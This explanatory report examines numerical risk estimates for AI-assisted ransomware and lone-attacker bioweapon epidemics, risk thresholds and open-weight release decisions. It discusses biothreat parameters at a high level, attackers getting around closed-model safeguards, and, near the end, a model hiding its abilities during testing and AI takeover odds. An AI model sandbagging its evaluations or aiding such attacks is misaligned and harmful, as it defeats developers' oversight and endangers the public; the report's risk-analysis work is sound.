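SaferAI's simulated experts were five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each given a description of a different cybersecurity specialist to imitate. Each analysed the benchmark task, proposed an estimate, looked for signs of over- or underconfidence and then gave a final answer. A human expert reviewed all the results for implausible values.

The researchers tested an earlier version of these estimators. It distinguished harder Cybench tasks from easier ones, it predicted more help from models that could do harder tasks, and its estimates changed in sensible directions when the researchers varied the attackers' skill or the victims' defences. When they used two different benchmarks to describe the same real models, its estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. These tests show that the estimator is consistent, but they can't show that it is right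 because nobody knows the true values.

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by at most 6% on average and 15% in any one case. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together, and the human panel's predicted increase in total damage was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. The table's totals of $245 million and $555 million are therefore low compared with the human panel's predictions.

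The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because all five were the same model and may have made the same mistakes. In the malware pilot, the language model's reasoning had resembled that of one of the two human groups, so replacing the panel with it would have left out the other group's view on the main disagreement.

Human reviewers can also miss mistakes, so Murray and colleagues tested one of theirs, a cybersecurity expert. They sent the expert twelve baseline probabilities with reasons for each, after falsifying three of the probabilities and their reasons. The expert objected to all three.

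Someone who picked three of the twelve values at random would find all three false ones only once in 220 tries on average. The result is less impressive if the expert also disputed many genuine values, since someone who disputed six at random would catch all three false ones about 9% of the time. The test also covered only attacks without AI, for which the expert had experience to draw on, so it doesn't show that anyone could spot a wrong estimate for a model that doesn't exist yet.

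### How far to trust the panels

Nine experts provide less information than they seem to when they share assumptions. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent opinions with this formula:

*independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)*

If the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, nine experts provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Their errors are almost certainly correlated to some degree because they all worked from the same tree, baseline figures and benchmark tasks. A route missing from the tree or a misleading benchmark would affect every answer.

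The experts' stated confidence is also hard to rely on. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range. SaferAI measured how closely each expert followed this pattern, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts gave unusual estimates without giving much wider ranges. One of them might have known something the others didn't, but they can't all have been right.

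Experience corrects such estimates slowly, as a 2005 survey shows. The American senator Richard Lugar asked 85 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation about attacks with weapons of mass destruction. On average, they gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Lugar's summary put the combined risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack as high as 70%. No nuclear attack and no major biological or radiological attack followed, but a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013.

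The survey's nuclear estimate may well have been too high, but ten years without an attack is only weak evidence of that. If the true chance of an attack in that period was 29%, there was still a 71% chance that none would happen. If it was 1%, the chance of no attack was 99%. The absence of an attack therefore favours the lower figure by only 1.4 to 1, although people sometimes cite the survey as proof that experts exaggerate.

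Ransomware estimates should be easier to test because attacks happen every day, but losses vary widely from year to year. Sophos's figures show average ransom payments rising 2.6-fold in one year and halving the next. If AI multiplied the damage in one scenario by 2.4, it could take several years to distinguish the increase from ordinary variation. An increase of around tenfold, as some of the human panel's answers imply, should be detectable much sooner.

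The benchmarks are also becoming outdated. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in late 2025. Models have improved greatly since, so the "late-2025" column is no longer a good guide to what attackers can use. An estimate made now would need harder tasks and a new round of questions.

### What open-weight release would change

SaferAI did not model the release of a particular model's weights, so the effect of a release has to be inferred from its parameters. In the AI columns, SaferAI assumes that attackers have complete access to the model's abilities, either because they got past a closed model's safeguards or because they modified an open one. It suggests that later versions could add a factor for how many attackers get this access. The most direct effect of open-weight release would be to raise that factor.

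Suppose 30% of attackers could get full use of a closed model, and 90% could if its developer published the weights (both shares are invented). Using the table's figures for late-2025 AI, we would expect damage of about $146 million a year with the closed model (0.3 × 245 + 0.7 × 104) and $231 million with the weights published. The release would add about $85 million a year in this one scenario, but almost nothing if an equally capable open model already existed.

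| Parameter | Likely effect of release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Up | Nobody can ban users, and modified copies need less skill to use |
| Attempts per attacker | Up slightly | Running costs may fall, but spreading through a network and negotiating ransoms still take people's time |
| Chance of success | Up at first, then uncertain | Attackers get help without refusals, while defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws |
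| Damage per success | Uncertain | Attackers may identify valuable data faster, but victims may also recover faster |

SaferAI left improvements in defence out of its models because it expected attackers to adopt AI sooner. That expectation is plausible for the small firms in this scenario, which have few security staff, but the omission makes the model one-sided as a guide to release decisions. Small improvements in defence multiply across the steps of an attack, just as small gains for attackers do. Defenders could cancel a 2.4-fold increase in damage by making each of the nine steps about 9% less likely to succeed, which would cut the chance of a successful attack by 58%.

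Small firms would get most of this benefit through the companies that write their software and run their security. Those companies can use an open model on private code without sending it to an outside provider. But attackers could use the weights from the day they are published, while a fix helps only once the customer installs it. A British government paper that SaferAI cites found that one device in ten may still lack a fix four months after it becomes available.

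## Estimating the risk of a biological attack

There is no recorded case of terrorists successfully using an infectious virus, so anyone estimating the risk of a deliberate epidemic has to rely almost entirely on combining estimates of its parts, whereas ransomware has a long record to draw on. Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, did this in 2025 for one narrow case, in which a lone attacker or a group of up to five people makes and releases a known virus. He defined an epidemic as an outbreak that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. He chose such small groups because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has the most room to improve their chances.

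### Six parameters and three groups

The model is a single chain of multiplication:

*deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D*

- **A** is the number of people with a given level of training and enough money for equipment.
- **L** is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
- **O** is the share of those who would also succeed outside the laboratory, where the authorities or a supplier might stop them.
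- **R** is the share who would put at least a month of effort into an attack in a given year.
- **E** is the chance that an attack turns into an epidemic.
- **D** is the number of deaths if it does.

The first three terms give the number of people who could carry out an attack. Multiplying by R gives attacks per year, and multiplying by E gives epidemics per year. At such low rates, the number of epidemics per year is almost the same as the annual probability of an epidemic.

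Training makes a large difference to L and R, so Righetti runs the chain separately for three groups and adds the results. The groups are people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (science graduates, for short), and everyone else.

### Where the values come from

The evidence is best for A and D. For A, Righetti took American degree statistics, discounted older graduates whose skills may be out of date, removed people without enough savings and scaled the result up to the world. For D, he used the death tolls of natural epidemics, which are heavy-tailed. Most of the averages he compared lie between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but they fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

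Experts disagree sharply about L. Some told Righetti that even a trained biologist would struggle to make a virus outside their own speciality, while others said most novices could do it. He therefore combined two survey questions, about how long attackers would keep trying and how likely they would be to succeed after a given time. He estimates that of those who put in one month, about a third would still be trying after three months, a sixth after six months and a twelfth after a year. The table combines these estimates with the survey's median answers for science graduates.

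| How long they keep trying | Share of those who start | Chance of success | Contribution to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | About 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28% |
| A year or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.97%** |

This is close to the 1% that Righetti uses. Most of it comes from the few people who would persist for a year, so an AI model would have to help people much sooner than that to raise L much. The survey answers behind these medians spanned several orders of magnitude. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy organisation, said such disagreements last partly because uncertain biological data and the role of hands-on skill make it hard to set credible baselines or measure what AI adds.

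To estimate O, Righetti looked at how often other difficult crimes succeed. In one database, 45% of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons succeeded, but only 21% of individuals' attempts to obtain biological weapons did. About 6% of plots to kill American presidents at least injured the target, and 78% of sophisticated heists succeeded. He chose a figure near the lower end for most people and a higher one for biologists, who have more plausible reasons for what they are doing.

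R is the hardest to estimate. Righetti found about two past cases of science graduates who might have chosen to cause an epidemic if they could, or roughly 0.01 per million people per year. Plots against American presidents occur about ten times as often relative to population. His figure for science graduates, 0.03 per million, lies between the two. He gives biologists a rate ten times higher, partly because they know more about what is possible and partly because people are more willing to try something when they expect to succeed.

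If these rates hold for everyone in the three groups, not only for those able to succeed, then about 2.6 people a year worldwide begin a serious attempt, and nearly all of them fail. A database that Righetti cites lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, or about 0.4 a year. The record certainly misses some cases. For example, the United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, but some experts believed the true number of people trying was above ten a year. Even so, the gap between 2.6 and 0.4 suggests that R may be too high for people without scientific training. An appendix to the report gives a much lower figure, about one in a billion per year for a typical person.

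E is 20%, with a range of 10% to 40%. It combines rough guesses about whether a suitable virus is already known, whether the attacker would pick it, and whether it would spread. Righetti withheld much of the reasoning because it is sensitive, so readers can't check this number as they can the others.

### The scenario with AI

Righetti then asks what would happen if AI models passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, access to AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. In the second, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges scores 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet had scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

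The table gives his inputs. Where AI changes a value, the second figure is the one with AI.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: would succeed outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
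| E: attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

R doubles for the two less trained groups because more people would try if their odds were better. O stays the same, although one of the two tests concerns planning, because Righetti assumes that two effects cancel out. AI would help with the plan, but the newcomers would be less able than the rare graduates who could have succeeded without AI.

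His published results, with 90% credible intervals in brackets, are:

| Result | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People who could carry out an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | About 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,200 to 305,000) |

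Using a standard US government value for preventing a death, Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year. But in about 99 years out of 100 there would be no deaths, and in the remaining year there could be millions.

Another scenario also assumes that AI can identify new viruses that could cause an epidemic. Righetti raises E to 30% and D to 10 million, which brings the annual probability to 1.3% and the deaths to 52,000. Most of the increase in deaths comes from the deadlier virus.

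One step in the main scenario seems to overstate the attacker's chance of success. The trial measures people who are paid to work at the task for three months, but by Righetti's own estimate, two-thirds of would-be attackers give up before then. If AI added 10 points only for those who kept going, L for science graduates would rise to about 4%, not 11%. The 4% figure could be too low if AI also made people less likely to give up. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no sign that models from mid-2025 came near the threshold.

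### Checking the table by hand

The published table almost certainly has the label for O reversed, describing it as the share who would be "caught or otherwise stopped". The same numbers appear as success rates in the section of the report that sets the parameter. Read literally, the label would also mean that the authorities stop trained biologists far more often than novices, which contradicts Righetti's reasoning. Reproducing the results with the literal label gives about 3.1 million capable people with AI help, whereas the reading used here gives 1.1 million, close to the published 981,000.

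With O as a success rate, each group's contribution is A × L × O × R:

| Attacks per 1,000 years | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 6.0 | 12.1 |
| Science graduates | 1.6 | 34.3 |
| Everyone else | 0.5 | 10.4 |
| **All attacks** | **8.1** | **56.8** |
| **Epidemics (20% of attacks)** | **1.6** | **11.4** |

The annual probability is therefore about 0.16% without AI help and 1.1% with it. Biologists' share of the attacks falls from three-quarters to a fifth with AI help, because non-biologists are a very large group and AI enables a noticeable fraction of them to attack, when few could without it.

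For the two less trained groups, O is 33% in the report's summary table but 26% in its later tables, and the text has an adjustment to 50%. The probability is 0.17% without AI and 1.4% with it if O is 33%, and 0.20% and 2.0% if O is 50%. The conclusion holds for all three values, but the choice matters for anyone reusing the model, because raising O from 26% to 50% nearly doubles the probability with AI.

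### Monte Carlo simulation

Multiplying single values by hand gives no idea of how uncertain the answer is. Righetti used Monte Carlo simulation for this, as did SaferAI for cyberattacks. The method has five steps:

1. Describe each uncertain input with a probability distribution instead of one number.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Put those values through the formula and record the result.
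4. Repeat this many times. Righetti did so 100,000 times.
5. Sort the results. The middle one is the median, and cutting off the lowest and highest 5% leaves the 90% credible interval.

A case small enough to do on paper shows what happens. Suppose the number of people able to attack is equally likely to be 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. Suppose the chance that any one of them causes an epidemic in a given year is equally likely to be one in a billion, one in 100 million or one in 10 million. That makes nine equally likely combinations:

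| Annual probability of an epidemic | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 |
| 0.001% | 2 |
| 0.01% | 3 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 1 |

The median is 0.01%, but the mean is 0.14%, nearly 14 times the median. One combination in nine accounts for most of the mean. Multiplying inputs generally raises the mean above the median, because the result can be far above the median when several inputs are high together but can never fall below zero.

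The same effect explains why the hand calculation doesn't match the simulation exactly. Righetti's published results are medians, which can't simply be added. He puts the median annual chance of an attack at 0.35% for biologists, 0.1% for science graduates and 0.05% for everyone else. These sum to 0.5%, yet the median for all three together is 1%, since the total is high whenever any one group's figure is high. An error in the opposite direction nearly cancels this one, because some inputs in the table are above the middle of their ranges. The 1% for science graduates, for instance, has a range of 0.1% to 4%, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 0.6%.

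They don't cancel for deaths. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, almost twice the published 2,000, because 2.5 million is a mean.

### Mean and median deaths

Righetti gives many inputs a lognormal distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. For such a distribution:

*mean = median × exp(σ² ÷ 2), where σ = ln(95th percentile ÷ 5th percentile) ÷ 3.29*

Here σ measures the spread, and 3.29 is the number of standard deviations between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve. The range for D is 0.1 million to 10 million deaths, so the median is about 1 million and σ is 1.4. The formula then gives a mean of about 2.7 million, close to the 2.5 million in the table.

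The formula makes a larger difference when applied to the final results. The intervals for deaths are so wide that the mean is about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI help and 58,000 with it. Righetti calls his medians of 2,000 and 14,000 "expected deaths", but that term usually refers to the mean. By the mean, the AI scenario adds about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000, and the cost is more than $400 billion instead of $100 billion.

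The probability needs the same correction. If an analyst thinks the annual risk of an epidemic is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.1%, the chance of one next year is the average, 0.6%. For Righetti's intervals, the mean probability is about 0.35% without AI help and 2.6% with it.

These means are rough, because they assume that the results are lognormal and they depend heavily on the upper tail, where the evidence is weakest. The median is less sensitive to extreme guesses, so it is a reasonable summary of the model's typical result. But weighing costs against benefits requires the mean, so anyone making an estimate should report both and label each.

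### Who could attack and who would try

A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect the estimate most. The simplest kind changes one input at a time and holds the rest fixed. The table shows the results of doing this for the hand calculation, moving each input across its 90% range. In the AI column, the improvement AI makes to each input it affects stays the same.

| Input | Range without AI | Annual probability without AI help | Annual probability with AI help |
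|---|---|---|---|
| R for science graduates | 0.003 to 0.3 per million | 0.13% to 0.44% | 0.5% to 7% |
| R for biology PhDs | 0.03 to 3 per million | 0.05% to 1.2% | 0.9% to 3.3% |
| E, for all groups | 10% to 40% | 0.08% to 0.32% | 0.6% to 2.3% |
| O for science graduates | 10% to 70% | 0.14% to 0.22% | 0.7% to 2.3% |
| L for biology PhDs | 5% to 50% | 0.07% to 0.34% | 0.9% to 1.5% |
| Number of biology PhDs | 40,000 to 400,000 | 0.07% to 0.36% | 1.0% to 1.5% |
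| L for science graduates | 0.1% to 4% | 0.13% to 0.26% | 1.1% to 1.3% |

The number of people who would try is the largest source of uncertainty in both columns. The willingness of biologists matters most without AI help, and that of science graduates matters most with it. For example, if the appendix's figure of one in a billion applied to everyone except biologists, and AI still doubled it, the probability with AI help would be about 0.3% instead of 1.1%.

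But the increase comes more from ability than from the largest source of uncertainty. If AI improved only people's ability, the hand estimate would rise from 0.16% to 0.69%. If it only doubled the willingness of the less trained groups, the estimate would rise to 0.20%. Both changes together would raise it to 1.1%, a much larger increase than the two separate increases combined. Righetti's simulations show the same interaction. If only L for science graduates rises to 10%, deaths stay below 10,000 a year, and if only their R rises to one per million, deaths stay below 33,000. If both rise, deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

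An analysis that changes one input at a time misses such combinations, so it should also include a few runs that change related inputs together. The analysis can also show that some errors don't affect the estimate of how much AI multiplies the risk. If R is ten times too high for every group, correcting it divides both probabilities by ten, and AI still multiplies the risk by seven. Laboratory trials can narrow the uncertainty about L. Estimates of R will be much harder to improve, although Righetti notes that governments may hold private information about foiled plots.

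### Eleven reviewers

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Each was asked to spend about five hours on it. They gave ranges for every parameter, saw the result the model calculated from them, and then gave an overall judgement, which could differ from that result. They could revise their answers after seeing a summary of everyone else's.

| Annual figures, medians | Without AI help | With AI help |
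|---|---|---|
| Probability, Righetti | 0.15% | About 1.0% |
| Probability, all reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Deaths, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Deaths, all reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The reviewers' agreement with Righetti gives his estimates less support than it appears to, because they had read a draft with his reasoning and estimates before giving their own. Their individual answers also varied widely around the medians, and in several cases one reviewer's 90% range didn't overlap with another's. Taken separately, the experts thought AI would raise the number of capable people to 350,000, about a third of Righetti's figure.

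Reviewers disagreed about the parameter that matters most. Four thought that people with technical training were less likely to become violent extremists, and two thought they were more likely. If biologists were no more willing to attack than other science graduates, the hand estimate would fall to 0.05% without AI help, but only to 0.9% with it. AI would then multiply the risk by 17 instead of seven. One reviewer doubted the whole procedure, writing that it "seems like it would compound any errors in estimation".

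A better test is the larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose participants hadn't seen the model. Their median estimate rose from 0.3% to about 2% in the scenario that Righetti considers most similar to his. He suggests that their starting figure was higher partly because it included laboratory accidents. Another reason could be the difference between means and medians, since a forecaster who gives a single probability should already have averaged over the possibilities. But the survey isn't fully independent, because Righetti helped to write it and used its answers for some of his inputs.

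Righetti's abstract on GovAI's website gives a rise in probability from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 deaths a year and $120 billion in damages. These probabilities match the reviewers' medians but differ from the headline probabilities in the full report.

### Attacks outside the model

The model covers only lone attackers using agents that spread from person to person. It leaves out states and organised groups, including any as large as Aum Shinrikyo, and agents that don't spread between people, such as anthrax. It also leaves out attacks on crops, thefts from laboratories and accidental releases. It focuses on AI spreading existing skills to more people and barely accounts for AI making the most skilled people more dangerous. Righetti therefore suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI models at this level. Righetti is right that the model omits other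 threats, but its estimate for lone attackers could still be too high, because R or L may be too high.

The model also omits imitation, which is a more serious problem because imitation would change the model's inputs. Terrorism comes in waves. For example, jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s. If a first successful attack made others ten times as willing to try, the annual probability with AI help would rise from about 1% to about 11%. Governments would also react, so the net effect of a first attack could be to raise or lower the risk of another.

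### How close the scenario is to open-weight release

Righetti estimated the AI scenario "absent further mitigations" to show decision-makers how valuable safeguards might be. This resembles the situation after a developer publishes a model's weights. The trial that defines the scenario gives participants models that answer risky questions without refusing, and nobody monitors or bans the attackers. Of the safeguards he recommends for such models, only filtering the training data would still apply once the weights were public.

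But the scenario assumes that every would-be attacker gets the full benefit of the model. After a real release, some wouldn't use it, and others would lack the hardware or the skill to run it well. The scenario also leaves out new defences outside the model, such as compulsory DNA screening, which would lower O.

The comparison also differs, because the trial's control group may use AI models from 2023. The scenario therefore measures the effect of several years of progress by all developers, not the marginal risk of one release. If, as in the ransomware example, 30% of would-be attackers could get full use of a closed model and 90% could if its developer published the weights, the hand calculation gives an annual probability of about 0.45% with the closed model and 1.04% with the open one. Publishing the weights would therefore add about 0.6 percentage points a year if no equally capable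 open model were available.

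## Using the estimate in a release decision and revising it afterwards

In the biological example, publishing the weights added roughly 0.6 percentage points a year to the risk of an epidemic. To decide whether to publish, a developer also needs a limit on acceptable risk or a way to weigh the risk against the benefits. Both are harder to apply when the top of the estimated range is 100 times the bottom.

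### Comparing a wide estimate with a limit

In an invented example, a regulator lets a release add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual probability of some disaster. Two analysts assess two models and reach the same median estimate of 0.05 percentage points, half the limit. Both uncertainty ranges are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale.

| Added risk, in points a year | Median | 90% interval | Mean | Chance that it exceeds the limit |
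|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.05 | 0.025 to 0.1 | 0.055 | 5% |
| Second model | 0.05 | 0.005 to 0.5 | 0.13 | 31% |

A regulator who looked only at the medians would approve both models, although the second has nearly a one-in-three chance of exceeding the limit. A usable rule therefore needs both a limit and a maximum acceptable chance of exceeding it. If that maximum were 10%, the first model would pass and the second would fail. For a model with a range as wide as the second's, the median would have to be a tenth of the limit to bring the chance of exceeding the limit down to 5%.

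Real estimates have ranges at least as wide. Righetti's median estimate for the annual probability of an epidemic with AI help was about 1%, but his range implies roughly a 15% chance that the true figure is above 5%.

Weighing harms against benefits still requires the mean. The chance of exceeding the limit shows how likely better evidence would be to reverse a decision to publish.

A rule of this kind rewards overconfidence, because an analyst can pass a model by reporting a narrower range. Tse and colleagues point out that estimates should have wider ranges for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled service, because nobody knows how long the safeguards will last. An open model would then need a lower median than a closed one to pass the same test.

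### Limits in other industries

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries set limits on acceptable risk, called risk thresholds. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is among the strictest. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of a member of the public dying unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries have a similar zone between unacceptable and broadly acceptable risk, where operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

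Limits for large accidents vary much more. Depending on the country and industry, the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people runs from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% before assuming any new AI capability. That is 3,000 times the loosest of these limits, and for a far deadlier event. The comparison is rough, since the industrial limits apply to particular activities and the epidemic could start anywhere in the world. Still, a developer can't simply copy a limit on total risk from another industry, because the existing risk would exceed it even if the model were harmless. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues prefer a limit on marginal risk, measured as an absolute increase.

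How strict a limit is also depends on how many dangers it covers. American regulators once allowed a rocket launch a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. If an AI developer applied a limit of 0.1 percentage points separately to ten kinds of attack, it could add one percentage point of risk in total without exceeding any of the limits. The period the limit covers matters too. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would suit companies' yearly planning, but admit that this could leave out biological weapons that take several years to develop. A one-year period suits published weights especially poorly, because attackers can use them indefinitely.

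AI companies and lawmakers have mostly specified the size of the harm but not its probability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if it cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't specify what probability of such harm would be too high. Some laws on advanced AI use lower thresholds. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says their definitions of a critical incident use thresholds such as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

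### Arguments about numerical limits

The best argument for a numerical limit is that a company has to choose it before seeing the estimate. Without one, a company that has spent heavily on a model can decide that almost any estimate is acceptable. A limit also lets a company compare different dangers in the same units, so it doesn't spend most of its safety budget on a smaller one. And it lets the company find the cheapest way to reduce the risk.

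The main argument against setting a limit on estimated risk is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes this easy to do. They suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the total. This makes manipulation harder but raises the chance that the assessors will imagine different attacks. People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which involves judgements about the value of a life and the interests of future generations. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

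"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds. If an estimate exceeds the risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but the release would not be blocked automatically. This approach is a sensible compromise for a closed model, since the developer can add safeguards later if the estimate proves too low. It works less well for open weights, which need lower capability thresholds than a closed service does.

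Practice has changed little since 2024. Tse and colleagues wrote in late 2026 that risk thresholds specific to open-weight models did not yet exist. Their framework sets no maximum probability of harm. Developers using it consider together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. A developer and a critic could therefore agree on all the test results and still disagree about whether a model was too risky to release.

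### The value of waiting

A developer can sometimes improve a decision by postponing it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Publishing it would bring 15 units of benefit, but would also cause 100 units of harm if the model is dangerous. The expected value of publishing now is 15 − (0.2 × 100), or −5, so the developer would do better to keep the model private.

Now suppose a perfect test costs 2. In the 80% of cases where the model is safe, the developer publishes it and gains 15. In the other 20%, it doesn't publish and gains nothing. Its average gain is (0.8 × 15) − 2, or 10. A release that looks like a mistake without the test is usually worthwhile with it, and the developer should be willing to pay up to 12 for the test.

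Real tests are less valuable than a perfect one because they make errors. If a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, the average falls to 5.4. If it catches only half of the dangerous models and still wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, the average is 0.3, barely better than never publishing. A test is worthless if the developer would publish regardless of the result, and a developer that pays for the test and does so averages −7.

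The calculation changes if the developer runs the model as an online service that it can withdraw. For simplicity, we assume that a service that was never withdrawn would bring the same benefits and cause the same harm as publication, and that the benefits and harm would build up at the same pace.

| Choice | If the model is safe (80%) | If it is dangerous (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 15 | −85 | −5 |
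| Keep the model private | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the perfect test, then publish if safe | 13 | −2 | 10 |
| Run a service and withdraw it after a tenth of the harm | 15 | −8.5 | 10.3 |
| Run a service and withdraw it after half the harm | 15 | −42.5 | 3.5 |

A service that the developer can withdraw quickly is worth slightly more than a perfect test, even though the developer launches it without knowing whether the model is dangerous. Most of this advantage disappears if the developer is slow to notice the harm. If all the harm comes from a single attack, such as the release of a virus, withdrawing the service afterwards prevents nothing, and the average is −5 again. Being able to withdraw a service is therefore most valuable against frequent, smaller harms such as fraud and ransomware.

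Anthropic showed in June 2026 how quickly a company can withdraw a hosted model. According to Khawam, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide, which also cut off its lawful customers.

Developers can also use an online service to learn about a model before publishing its weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider public through its online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The partners' tests could reveal a great deal. But if few people misuse the online service, this shows only that the model is fairly safe with the provider's controls in place, and attackers may be waiting for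 the weights.

### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

In 2025, Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that its Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons. Soon afterwards, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt weighed the costs and benefits of open weights. He estimated that if developers published the weights of models that really could give this help, about 100,000 more people would die each year in expectation than in a world where no such open models existed and closed ones had good safeguards. He stressed that the figure was very uncertain.

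He explained that most of the deaths would come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. He thought open models would raise the annual chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". But an increase of 0.1 percentage points would add only 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 percentage points.

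Greenblatt's post contains several possible explanations for the gap, though he didn't publish a calculation that closes it. "Somewhat more" could mean 0.15%, which would give 45,000 deaths. He also expected the harm to be heavy-tailed, so a few pandemics might be much worse than COVID-19. An extra one-in-5,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 300 million people would add 60,000 deaths, bringing the total to 105,000. He also worried that early attacks might inspire others, as mass shootings do. The total therefore depends heavily on events worse than any in recent memory, for which there is almost no evidence.

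Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths is about twice the increase in the means from Righetti's model and about eight times the increase in the medians. Righetti counted only small groups using known viruses, so a broader estimate should be higher. Greenblatt's figure also assumes that such models are freely available, so it is a rough upper limit on what one developer's release would add. If another company were going to publish an equally capable model two months later, the first release would account for about 17,000 deaths.

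Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, for a total cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large. But he thought the total benefits probably outweighed the costs, because open models could reduce a much larger danger. He estimated a roughly 30% chance that AI systems would take control from humans, and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average, from takeover and other causes.

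Open weights could reduce that danger mainly by letting researchers outside the AI companies study a model's internal workings and retrain it freely, and by showing the public what advanced AI can do. Since 20% of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people, open models would need to reduce the expected deaths by only one part in 16,000 to offset 100,000 deaths.

That makes the argument powerful but fragile. Nobody can measure an effect of one part in 16,000, and open models might have the opposite effect. Greenblatt acknowledged that they could help outsiders speed up AI progress in general, which he thought was probably bad. Because the deaths seemed more certain than the benefits, he refused to campaign for open-weight releases, and argued only that people who worry most about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against them. He would probably oppose open weights once models could greatly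 speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

Other people who read his argument raised several objections:

- **Safety researchers rarely use the largest open models.** One critic found that they mostly used much smaller ones, so developers could publish those and keep the most capable models private. Greenblatt replied that researchers did use fairly large models and would use larger ones as their tools improved. He conceded a substantial chance that further open releases would hardly matter for safety.
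- **Terrorists seldom try to cause as much damage as possible.** People have thought of many cheap and destructive attacks that nobody has carried out. Greenblatt agreed that this lowers the risk substantially, but said it was hard to be confident that nobody at least slightly competent would try. His estimate needs only a few such people.
- **A model could hide its abilities during testing.** A developer might then publish a far more dangerous model than it intended. Greenblatt had already accepted that developers might underestimate a model, though he thought they would probably stop publishing weights once they recognised the danger.

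The objection about research use is the most damaging because it concerns the benefit that has to outweigh the deaths, and people can check it by counting which models safety researchers use. Better access to closed models would further weaken the case for open weights, as Greenblatt himself noted, because researchers could do much of the same work without published weights.

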